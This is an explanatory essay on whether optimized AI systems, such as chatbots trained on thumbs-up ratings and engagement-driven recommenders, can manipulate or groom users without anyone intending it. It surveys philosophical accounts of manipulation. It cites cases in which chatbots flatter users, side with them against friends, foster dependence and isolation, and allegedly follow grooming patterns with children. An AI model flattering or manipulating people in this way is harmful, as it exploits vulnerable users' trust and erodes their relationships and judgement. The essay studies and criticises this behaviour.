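# Whether an optimized AI system can groom or manipulate without intent

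## The question and its terms

An optimized AI system behaves as it does because training reinforced behaviour that scored well on some measure, such as how long people watch or how often they click a thumbs up. Such systems recommend videos, rank posts and hold conversations. Critics often accuse them of manipulating users and, in the case of chatbots, of grooming them. Both words normally describe something one person does to another on purpose, and philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether the words apply to a system that nobody built to do either.

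Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up ratings, and one of those users is lonely. At first she talks to the chatbot on evenings when her friends are busy. Its replies are warm and mostly agree with her, and she gives a thumbs up to the ones she likes. When she complains that a friend has cancelled dinner, the chatbot takes her side. After some weeks she turns down an invitation to stay in and talk to it, and she would sincerely say that she now prefers the chatbot's company to her friends'. She accepted each small step, and the engineers, who wanted replies that people like, didn't plan any of them.

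The case is invented but plausible. In joint research on ChatGPT, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who saw the chatbot as a friend who could fit into their personal life were more likely to experience negative effects from using it. Long daily use was also associated with worse outcomes. These are correlations, so unhappiness may as easily lead to heavy use as result from it.

Whether the chatbot manipulated or groomed this user is a separate question from whether what happened deserves the condemnation that people reserve for human manipulators and groomers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) similarly separates an "identification question" from an "evaluation question". In one of its cases, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. The interrogator has clearly manipulated someone, but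 seems justified. A person might also deny that software can manipulate anybody and still think that the company wronged the lonely user. The two questions are harder to separate for grooming, because the word already implies condemnation. It is less clear what that condemnation rests on. If it rests on the groomer's purpose, it may not apply to the chatbot, but it may apply if it rests on the pattern of steps or on the state the victim ends up in.

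### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Steady, flattering agreement is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons. If the chatbot had pointed out that the friend had cancelled three times running, it would have given the lonely user a reason, perhaps a good one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion as cutting a person's acceptable choices down to one. If the chatbot had threatened to delete months of her conversations unless she stayed in, it would have moved towards coercion.

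Manipulation belongs somewhere in that remaining space, but philosophers disagree about where. Some hold that it bypasses the target's reasoning, others that it tricks the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt, and others that it applies pressure short of force. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as central. On their view, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though their targets can see them happening. The space also includes plenty of innocent influence. A graphic warning about smoking may tell the smoker nothing new and work entirely on the feelings, yet it is not obviously manipulation.

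A rough working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses, distorts or wears down a person's reasoning while leaving the choice nominally theirs. The dispute is over whether the definition should also require that somebody intended this.

### Intended, foreseen, reckless, accidental

An intention is an aim that guides what an agent does. Suppose four engineers each build the same chatbot and meet the same lonely user.

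- Anna wants users to drift away from their friends, because isolated people subscribe for longer. She intends the effect.
- Ben wants high ratings. He expects that some lonely people will withdraw, regrets it, and carries on. He foresees the effect without intending it.
- Carla has read enough to suspect a problem and releases the chatbot without looking into it. She is reckless.
- David has no reason to expect anything of the kind. As far as he is concerned, the effect is an accident.

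Anna and Ben would respond differently if the effect failed to appear. If a user made up with her friends, Anna would treat that as a fault to fix, while Ben would be relieved. For the user, all four cases are the same.

An effect of training can be an accident from the engineer's point of view and still be unlike a slip of the hand, which happens once and for no reason connected with its result. David's chatbot may treat every lonely user the same way because training rewarded that treatment. Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive for a behaviour if it raises the system's score during training. An incentive can exist even if nobody created it on purpose, and a system can fail to act on one because it had too little data or training.

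### How a system is optimized

Training of this kind needs a score, many trials, and a rule for strengthening whatever scores well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

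On the evening of the cancelled dinner, the model could suggest that the user ring her friend, or it could tell her that she deserves better. If people in her mood approve of the second reply slightly more often, each round of training makes the model more likely to produce that reply and whatever features it shares with other approved replies. Over enough rounds, a small difference in approval can become a habit. The score records that a user clicked, but not why she clicked or how her friendships stood two months later.

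On video sites and social feeds, the score is usually some form of engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent and return visits. A ranking system estimates how likely each item is to produce engagement and puts the most likely items first. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on it. They also note that companies have had to deliberately lower angry posts and clickbait in the rankings. This is some evidence that ranking systems had learned to favour such material, although supply and demand among users probably explains part of it.

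User feedback is a different kind of score. It measures approval that users express directly, such as with a thumbs up, and it can push a system in a different direction from engagement. The closest published example to the lonely user's chatbot comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers first trained a second model, on a million examples, to predict which replies would get one. They used its predictions as part of the chatbot's score, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users with at least a million prompts for each version. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline. The largest gains came in role-play,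 relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

That version also said goodbye too much, sometimes turn after turn, with phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages in the training data with "bye" in them were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. Nobody planned this effect of optimization, and it counts against a simple reading of the lonely user's story. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to wind conversations up, which a designer trying to make a clinging companion would be unlikely to choose. Han and colleagues did not measure friendships, however, so their experiment leaves open whether anyone's attachments changed.

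### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests, is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Participants in the paper's experiments trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, so a developer who optimizes for either approval or return visits has little reason to remove sycophancy.

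The best-known episode came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

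*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after training on human preferences, but other recent measurements suggest that such training is not always the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through their training and found most of the sycophancy in place before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the term covers two behaviours. Every model that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, whereas giving up a stated answer as soon as the user objects appeared almost entirely after later training. These were openly published models, not products tuned on live users' ratings, so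 the results do not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause in OpenAI's case. They do mean that a model may flatter because people write flattering things, and not because flattery once earned approval, a difference that is decisive for some accounts of manipulation.

### Where an intention might lie

The claim that nobody intended the grooming or manipulation covers the people who designed the training, the company that released the product and kept it running, and the system itself. Each needs a separate check, because showing that one lacked intent doesn't show that the others lacked it.

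*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which the designer does not intend to manipulate anyone. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by watching time. The trained algorithm ends up showing propaganda for insurrection alongside advertisements for guns, because viewers keep watching whether the videos attract or repel them. The engineer had no idea this would happen, and so did not manipulate the viewers, even if someone or something else did.

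Companies are harder to clear than any single engineer, since they usually hold more information. Before the GPT-4o update went out, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because tests with users had gone well, and later called that the wrong decision. By its own account, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and gave a less forgiving account. According to the summary in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. Neither account suggests that the company wanted to harm anyone, and the Times report, which The Star ran as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT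 users lost touch with reality* (2025), said that OpenAI had destabilized some users "inadvertently". But whether this was an accident or recklessness may depend on how clear the warning was.

A company's stated aims help only a little in establishing its intent. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not aim to hold people's attention but does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. People return to useful tools as well as compulsive ones, so return figures alone don't show the company's purpose. Even if a company did not foresee an effect at launch, it acts knowingly once complaints arrive.

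The Cardiff essay assumes that algorithms have no intentions at all. Carroll and colleagues allow a weaker sense of intention, in which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective, though researchers have not agreed on how to test for this. A chatbot that works out a plan before it replies fits this sense better than a formula that ranks videos, which fits it poorly.

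### Grooming

Grooming is a gradual process of building trust and shifting boundaries that prepares a person to be exploited. People disagree about whether it requires a conscious purpose.

The word "grooming" came to be used for chatbots mainly because of parents and their lawyers. In 2025, a parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee that their teenage son had become the target of "online grooming and psychological abuse" through Character.AI, an app on which people talk to customizable characters. According to Futurism's *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*, lawyers for other families suing the company said its chatbots' conversations followed known patterns of grooming, such as establishing trust, isolating the victim and desensitizing the victim to violence. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*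 (2026) reported that Kentucky became the first state to bring such a case in January 2026, accusing the company of preying on children.

These are allegations, and they describe a sequence of events as the child saw it. A parent who later reads the messages can recognize that sequence without knowing what, if anything, lay behind it. The lonely user's weeks also show clear signs of trust and shifting boundaries. Exploitation is harder to identify, because the chatbot has no obvious use for her and the company gets a customer who comes back every evening.

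## Accounts on which manipulation needs an intention

Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report in *Online manipulation* that philosophers almost always portray manipulation as intentional. The philosopher Marcia Baron finds it strange for someone to apologize for manipulating a friend while saying he had no idea he was doing it, because the apology implies that people can manipulate each other by accident. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements. The general one is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific one is that the manipulator must also have an intention with a particular content, such as getting the victim to make a mistake. If a chatbot has no intentions, it meets neither requirement. The engineers who built it can form intentions, but they may not have had the specific intention required.

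### The argument from chance

The main argument for requiring an intention is that far too many things would count as manipulation without one. Cardiff University's essay on manipulative machines describes Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him any reason to want it. If any influence that bypasses reasoning were manipulation, the stranger would have manipulated Daniel without intending to.

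Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, gives an example closer to the online cases. Alice has been scrolling through photos of her friends at parties and feels bad about her quiet evenings. Her friend Brandon happens to message her about a concert, and she agrees to go while in no state to decide well. Brandon didn't know about her mood, so he didn't manipulate her. In the original version, Alice sees an advertisement instead, because an algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photos. It is much harder to deny that this version involves manipulation.

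The argument shows that a definition based only on effects is too broad, but not that the missing condition is an intention. Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in, whereas the advertisement appeared because of how people in her mood tend to react. Some philosophers use that difference to add a condition about why the influence occurs, instead of one about intention. The lonely user's chatbot also differs from the stranger in the restaurant. If training made it side with upset users because they approved, that behavior is not a coincidence.

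Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues on more practical grounds that it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. A person may be wrong about what is true, or about what would be good for somebody else, but usually knows what she is trying to do. This is a good reason to define manipulation by intention in rules for individuals. It is a weaker reason in rules for companies, which can measure a product's effects on its users and correct them without examining anyone's motives.

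### Baron: an aim pursued recklessly

Baron requires less than her example of the apology suggests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she thinks "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough. The manipulator aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how she gets them to do it. Harrison (2015), in *Manipulation*, a review of the essay collection in which Baron makes this argument, stresses that the intention need not be conscious and need not be an intention to manipulate. A salesman who says whatever seems likely to close a sale can therefore manipulate his customer while thinking of himself as merely persuasive.

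This makes the apology a little less strange. The salesman might honestly say he hadn't realized he was manipulating anyone, even though he was trying to get the customer to buy.

According to the Cardiff essay, most philosophers working on manipulation accept a similar pair of conditions: the manipulator intends, consciously or unconsciously, to get the target to do something, and shows too little concern for the target as an agent. In earlier work, Baron explained what is wrong with this attitude by treating manipulativeness as an Aristotelian vice of excess. The manipulative person steers other people too much, in the wrong ways, or towards the wrong ends. A person who won't even try to stop a drunk friend from driving home is at the opposite extreme.

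Baron's account gives different verdicts on the four engineers who might have built the lonely user's chatbot. Anna, who wants users to drift away from their friends, clearly manipulates them. Ben only wants high ratings, but he expects some lonely people to withdraw and carries on. He is trying to get people to approve of the chatbot's replies, and he is reckless about the method. Baron's conditions therefore seem to cover him, and also Carla, who suspects a problem and chooses not to look into it. David has no reason to expect any harm, so he is not reckless and does not manipulate anyone.

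Ben manipulates users only into clicking the thumbs up. Their withdrawal from friends is a side effect, though a much more serious one than the click. The first condition also risks being stretched too far, since nearly every business wants customers to like what it sells and come back, and so has the required aim. Recklessness then has to separate the manipulators from the rest, so the verdict depends on what the makers knew and when. For OpenAI's April 2025 update, it depends heavily on whether the testers' unease was a clear enough warning to make the launch reckless.

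### Manne: motives the manipulator doesn't see

The philosopher Kate Manne asks how much of a manipulator's purpose has to be conscious. In her example, Joan sends lavish presents to some relatives who she thinks neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

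Anyone who thinks manipulation needs a conscious plan can deny that Joan is manipulative, but this reply is harder to accept in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that young children sometimes behave in ways that people naturally call manipulative, although the children may be too young to form the complicated intentions that some theories require. For some adults, manipulation is a habit or part of a personality disorder. It would be odd to conclude that none of these people can manipulate.

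Joan is more useful for understanding the companies than the chatbot. Suppose Ben tells himself he is giving people what they like, but always finds a reason to reject changes that would make lonely users less dependent. His colleagues might reasonably conclude that he wants the dependence, whatever he says. They would have better evidence if he also rejected changes that reduced dependence without affecting ratings, since a concern for ratings couldn't explain that.

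The chatbot is a harder case because Joan has a motive that explains her gifts, even though she doesn't recognize it. Past approval may explain the chatbot's flattery in a roughly similar way, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot wants approval as Joan wants attention. Manne's example makes manipulation without awareness more plausible, but not manipulation without a mind. Whether a trained system could meet some formal definition of intent is a separate question.

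### Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden exploitation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation with online influence in mind. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting her.

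The weaknesses may be common to nearly everybody, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or particular to one person. As an example of the second kind, Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. Under the definition, Facebook would be manipulating the teenagers if it secretly used the information to steer their choices, but not merely by having it.

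Susser and colleagues emphasize secrecy because they think people can take account of influences they know about. The lonely user can allow for her friend's attempt to cheer her up when she decides whether to believe him, but only if she knows he is trying. If she discovers a hidden influence later, she will feel "played". When a guilt trip is obvious, they suspect that the person behind it tried to hide the strategy and failed. They regard attempted concealment as central, and say that strictly speaking the manipulation succeeds only if the target doesn't notice.

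The user's loneliness is a weakness of the relevant kind, and the chatbot's warmth works on her partly because of it. The influence is also at least partly hidden. She can see that the chatbot agrees with her, but she can't easily see that it may agree because thousands of people in a similar mood rewarded agreement. She may miss this simply because the process is complicated, not because anyone tried to conceal it. No one picked out her loneliness as something to use, either. Training may have produced replies that work on lonely people without any engineer having thought about lonely people.

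Of the four engineers, only Anna is likely to meet this definition, if she also hides her strategy from users. She has a good reason to hide it, since users who knew that the company wanted them isolated would probably cancel their subscriptions. Ben and Carla may be reckless, but they aren't trying to exploit a weakness in secret.

### Noggle: leading someone astray

Noggle compares manipulating a person to adjusting her "psychological levers", mainly belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true and attention should go to what is relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. For Noggle, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals, and an action counts as manipulation "if and only if the relevant intention is present".

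For Noggle, the relevant ideals are the ones the influencer accepts for the person being influenced. He bases this on a comparison with lying. Whether someone is lying depends on whether he believes what he says, not on whether it is true. In the same way, someone manipulates if he tries to produce a feeling that he himself thinks is out of place.

In one of Noggle's examples, which is very close to the cancelled dinner, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter would naturally feel a little sad, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, manipulates him by trying to make him angry with her instead. If Paul had believed that Mary had behaved badly, he might have said the same things to Peter without manipulating him.

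When the chatbot tells the lonely user that she deserves better than a friend who cancels, it may be using Paul's words. To apply Noggle's test to the chatbot itself, we would need to know whether it regards her anger as out of place. We could ask the same model, in a neutral conversation, how a person should feel about a cancelled dinner. If it recommended mild disappointment there but encouraged anger in an upset user, that would look a little like insincerity. But the model may just produce different text for different prompts, so the inconsistency wouldn't show that it was trying to lead anyone astray.

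Noggle's test also classes fewer people as manipulators than Baron's does. Ben foresees that some users will make bad decisions about their friendships, but he isn't trying to bring those decisions about, so he doesn't manipulate them. Even Anna might not count as a manipulator if she sincerely believed that chatbots make better company than people, because she would be moving users towards what she regards as the right attitude. Noggle accepts results of this sort. When a colleague suggested, as a counterexample, an advertiser who sincerely believes in a product and sells it by non-rational means, Noggle replied that the sincerity is what keeps the advertiser from being a manipulator.

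Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that manipulators usually don't care whether their victims make a mistake. They want the victims to do something and use whatever works. He describes a politician who has no interest in the environment but wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. Klenk thinks the politician has manipulated the voters, even though they respond sensibly and he isn't trying to make them reason badly. Not everyone will share Klenk's reaction to this case. His general point about indifference is stronger, and it fits training on approval well, because a thumbs-up score rewards good and bad advice alike if the user approves of it.

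Noggle has since extended the theory. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he argues that inducing mistakes is common to all ordinary manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this covers cases of pressure, such as nagging, which don't seem to involve trickery. A person who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs, but she acts against her own better judgement, and Noggle counts that as a mistake too. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way.

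The lonely user could have made either sort of mistake. She may have wrongly come to believe that her friend doesn't care about her. Or she may have known that she would be better off going out, and stayed in because the chatbot was easier. The mistake is harder to identify once she sincerely prefers the chatbot's company, because her preference then fits her judgement. Any mistake would have to have come earlier, perhaps in the anger that the chatbot encouraged on the evening of the dinner.

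Noggle's newer account makes it less clear than his 1996 paper did whether a chatbot without intentions can manipulate. The encyclopedia describes the newer account in terms of how the influence works and doesn't mention what the manipulator intends, so on that description it could apply to software. But Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) reports that a 2020 version still required the manipulator to intend the victim's mistake, which would again exclude such a chatbot.

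### Is the system only a tool?

Defenders of an intention condition can reply that a chatbot no more manipulates people than a forged letter does. If there is any manipulation, the people who made or deployed the system are doing it. Jongepier and Klenk explain that if technology can't have intentions, its contribution to manipulation may be "purely instrumental". The technology could still make manipulation worse, for instance by letting a human manipulator reach more people or tailor the message to each of them.

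This is right for Anna, who built the chatbot to serve her purpose. The reply is harder to defend when the makers did not choose the method of influence. The clearest example of this is much simpler than a chatbot.

In an A/B test, a designer randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and compares the results, such as sales. The Cardiff post on theories of manipulation, drawing on a 2023 book by Harry Brignull, describes how companies can automate this process, so that software compares the versions and puts the winner on the site without anyone approving it. The designer may only want a page that is "good" in some vague sense, but the winner may exploit visitors, for example by making it look as if the offer is about to expire.

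The designer has intentions, but they don't seem to be the ones these accounts require. She wasn't trying to make visitors reason badly, so she did not manipulate them by Noggle's 1996 test. Susser and colleagues require secretly exploiting a weakness, and she wasn't doing that either, because she didn't know that the page did so. Baron's account gives a less definite answer, because the designer did want visitors to buy something and let the software choose the means. If she knew that such tests often select deceptive pages and didn't check, she was reckless. If she had no reason to suspect it, nobody manipulated the visitors, even though the page works just as a manipulator's would.

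One could save the tool reply by requiring less of the designer than an intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the possibility of calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from manipulating users. One of two identical pages could then be manipulative and the other not, because only the second page's designer had been careful enough. That sounds odd, but people already accept something similar about lying, since the same false sentence can be a lie from one person and an honest mistake from another.

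Taking care is also easier with a web page than with a chatbot. The designer can look at the winning page and see the false deadline. Ben can't read every conversation, and a reply that takes the user's side may be harmless in one conversation but harmful in the fortieth. But once either of them learns what the system does and decides to keep it running, the defense that nobody chose the method is much weaker.

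Graff doubts that blaming the company as a whole works. Most philosophers who have analysed group intentions think that these intentions reduce to, or belong to, the individuals in the group. In a large company, a harm may have been foreseeable to everyone together but not to any individual. Inferring a company's intentions from its conduct and public statements also means relying on material that the company controls carefully. Critics in one case treated Google's advice to app developers on maximizing revenue as evidence of a manipulative intention. Graff replies that a wish for revenue does not show what kind of influence the company means to use to get it.

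In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarize a different proposal by Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who treat manipulation through maximizing engagement as an emergent phenomenon, comparable to collective action, and don't trace it to any individual's intentions. This may well describe what happens on a large platform. But accepting it means granting the main objection to the tool reply, which was supposed to find a particular person or group whose intentions made the influence manipulative.

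### What the harm is if it isn't manipulation

These philosophers can all accept that the lonely user has something to complain about. Noggle says explicitly that influence can be wrong without being manipulative. In his view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, but may be doing something worse than a person who only pretends to be racist. By the same reasoning, a company that didn't manipulate its users might still have treated them selfishly or carelessly.

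Without an intention, a particular kind of insult would be missing. Harrison, discussing Baron's view of coercion, compares being forced across the road by a barking dog with being forced across by a person's threats. The loss of freedom may be the same, but only the person wrongs the pedestrian and takes away some of her dignity. Anna's user and David's user have lost the same evenings with their friends, but only Anna's user could say that someone had wronged her in this way, because nobody set out to take those evenings from David's user.

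Graff offers the most developed description of the remaining wrong, though he deliberately leaves open whether to call it manipulation. He thinks online influence is wrong, unless something outweighs it, when it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. On his account, autonomy requires at least that a person can act for good reasons and that her decisions fit reasonably well with her wider commitments and plans. If the lonely user values her friendships but keeps turning down invitations after flattering conversations with the chatbot, her decisions no longer fit her commitments. If she has stopped valuing those friendships, the second condition is harder to apply, because Graff also says that autonomous people change their commitments in the light of experience. Someone would then have to show that the chatbot weakened her ability to judge what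 she had reason to do.

On this view the wrong is a form of negligence. Graff compares it to the wrong a housing company does when its building collapses on its tenants, and to exposing people to asbestos. Someone who has breathed in asbestos dust has a complaint even if she never develops cancer. Likewise, a user has a complaint if a company recklessly endangered her autonomy, even if she can't prove that the chatbot changed her mind. This view would cover Ben and Carla without settling exactly what they intended, but not David, who could not have predicted the risk. A developer who trains a chatbot on a thumbs-up signal now would find it hard to claim David's excuse, because OpenAI has published an account of how that signal may have helped to make its model sycophantic.

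## Accounts of manipulation without an intention

If manipulation requires an intention, David's chatbot manipulated nobody, even though it affected the lonely user just as Anna's would have. Some philosophers define manipulation without mentioning intentions, so they need another way to exclude accidental influences that nobody would call manipulation, such as the stranger making Daniel want a drink.

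### Looking only at the influence

Noggle holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to move someone away from them. The philosopher Anne Barnhill also defines manipulation by these ideals, but she does not require that the manipulator try to move anyone away from them. On her account, manipulation is direct influence on a person's beliefs, desires or emotions that makes the person fall short of these ideals, typically in ways that are not in the person's interest.

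One of Barnhill's examples, quoted by Klenk, shows the difference. Janice has booked a trip to New York City, but her father, Mike, thinks it is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely thinks she ought to feel this guilty. By Noggle's 1996 test he isn't manipulating her, because he is moving her towards what he regards as the right emotion, but on Barnhill's account he is manipulating her if the situation doesn't call for so much guilt.

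Allen Wood goes further and allows that advertising, for example, can manipulate people even if no individual is manipulating them. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she sees them and tries to ignore them, but begins to wonder whether she should have children after all. Klenk uses the case to show that manipulation need not be hidden. The case also fits Wood's view, since software could have chosen those advertisements without any person thinking about Zaire.

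Under the simpler definition in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015), a statement or action is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The chatbot's flattery probably qualifies. When the friend cancelled dinner, the chatbot encouraged the user's anger and gave her very little to think about. Barnhill's account also counts this as manipulation if the anger was out of proportion and bad for her. Neither judgment depends on what anyone at the company was thinking.

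### The streak of mud

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), object that definitions of manipulation based only on the influence are too broad. In their example, a streak of mud misleads Jane into thinking it is a crack. Suppose the mud is on a vase she was about to buy, and she leaves the shop without the vase. She has acted on a false belief, perhaps against her interests, but the mud didn't manipulate her.

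Pepp and colleagues want a condition that excludes both the mud and the stranger in the restaurant but still allows an algorithm to manipulate people. Requiring a manipulator to be an agent would exclude the mud but not the stranger, who is an agent. It would also exclude any algorithm that isn't an agent, and whether such an algorithm can manipulate people is the question in dispute.

They summarize their proposal in Cardiff University's essay on manipulative machines. A feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if:

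- it tends to influence people's behaviour in ways that bypass their rational decision-making; and
- this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

An intention is one way to satisfy the second requirement, the explanatory condition, but there are others. Anna's chatbot satisfies the condition because she built it to flatter lonely users, knowing what flattery would do to them.

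Suppose that muddy streaks like this one often mislead buyers, and that this is enough to meet the proposal's first requirement. Whether the streak also meets the explanatory condition depends on why it is there. If somebody left it by handling the vase with dirty hands, it would be there even if nobody had ever mistaken mud for a crack. Its tendency to mislead people then doesn't explain its presence, so it fails the condition. But if a rival buyer had smeared the mud on the vase to put Jane off, the streak would be there because of the mistake it tends to cause, and the rival would have used it to manipulate her.

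The Cardiff essay's imaginary Instagram algorithm, which shows people propaganda, meets both requirements. It meets the first because viewers' strong reactions keep them scrolling, so they watch more propaganda than they would have rationally chosen to. It meets the second because those reactions help to explain why the algorithm recommends propaganda, even though the engineer never expected it to. In training, it became more likely to show whatever people watched for longest, and they watched propaganda. If they had switched it off in disgust, the algorithm would have learned to show less of it.

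David's chatbot passes in the same way if it flatters users because they approved of flattery during training. But optimization can also produce behaviour for other reasons. Meta's chatbot, for example, said extra goodbyes because training picked up a link between goodbyes and hearts in old messages. That link could have existed even if saying goodbye had no effect on anyone, so the goodbyes probably fail the explanatory condition.

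Flattery is a harder case because, as Yang and colleagues found, much of it can appear before a model is trained on people's preferences. A model that flatters because it learned to predict text by people who flatter each other seems to fail the condition, since its users' reactions played no part. A defender of the condition could reply that the model copied a habit people have because it works. But people also use clear explanations and polite greetings because they work, so this reply makes it hard to say which copied habits are the model's own manipulation.

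It may be better to ask why the flattery persists. Suppose a company tests a less flattering version of its chatbot, finds that fewer users come back, and drops the new version. The flattery then persists because of its effect on users, even if that effect doesn't explain where it came from. On this reading, a chatbot could start to meet the condition long after its training ended.

Pepp and colleagues think the algorithm itself is the manipulator in such cases, but they don't conclude that it is to blame. They think companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing systems that might manipulate people, and that the intentions of particular engineers are not the main concern. David's chatbot can therefore manipulate the lonely user even if David has done nothing wrong.

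Pepp and colleagues consider three ways to understand the claim that machines manipulate people:

- **Keep the present concept.** A small change to existing theories based on influence may be enough to cover machines.
- **Allow loose talk.** It may not matter whether machines literally manipulate anyone, as long as speaking as if they do helps people make sense of their dealings with them.
- **Reform the concept.** People could ask what the concept of manipulation is for, and change it so that it serves that purpose better.

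They tentatively favour reform. The Cardiff essay mentions that an intention-free concept could help to work out who is responsible for the harm and to prevent some of it. If this is the aim, the fact that people normally use "manipulation" for something intentional isn't a decisive objection. A better objection is that the reformed word would still sound condemnatory. People condemn manipulators partly for their motives, so reformers would need a further argument to show that a system without motives deserves the same response.

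### Klenk: indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024) builds his definition on the indifference that he thinks intention-based theories overlook. *Rethinking Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain the choice of means. Someone who honestly persuades a friend chooses an argument because it shows her why she should do something, while a manipulator chooses whatever works, whether or not it reveals such reasons.

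Klenk's earlier definition required a manipulator who intended someone to do, think or feel something, and who disregarded whether the chosen method revealed any reasons for it. The newer version can refer to functions instead of these mental states. For example, some websites make it tiring to cancel a subscription. The function of this design is to keep customers, and that explains the design even if no individual intended it. Similarly, the function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching. When it offers someone an extremist video, its function is not to show them a reason to watch it.

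This is close to the explanatory condition, since both depend on why the influence occurs. Pepp and colleagues require a bad influence to be part of what explains the behaviour, whereas Klenk requires a good explanation to be absent. The difference matters when training uses several scores at once, as Meta's did. Suppose that a warm reply survived training partly because it bypassed users' judgement and partly because it was helpful. Pepp and colleagues can count it as manipulation, because the bypassing need only be part of the explanation. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons played a decisive role, so on his account the same reply might not be manipulation if the reward for helpfulness was strong enough and really rewarded giving people reasons.

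*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. When the friend cancelled dinner, a chatbot with that aim might have asked whether she often cancels. The actual chatbot immediately took the user's side, and that difference would be a sign of manipulation. But the test depends on someone's view of what the better reply would have been, and reasonable people can disagree about that when the subject is a friendship.

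Klenk doubts that the text alone can show whether a message is manipulative. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. If he is right, researchers can't find all of a chatbot's manipulation by searching transcripts for manipulative wording. They also need to know how the system came to produce the text.

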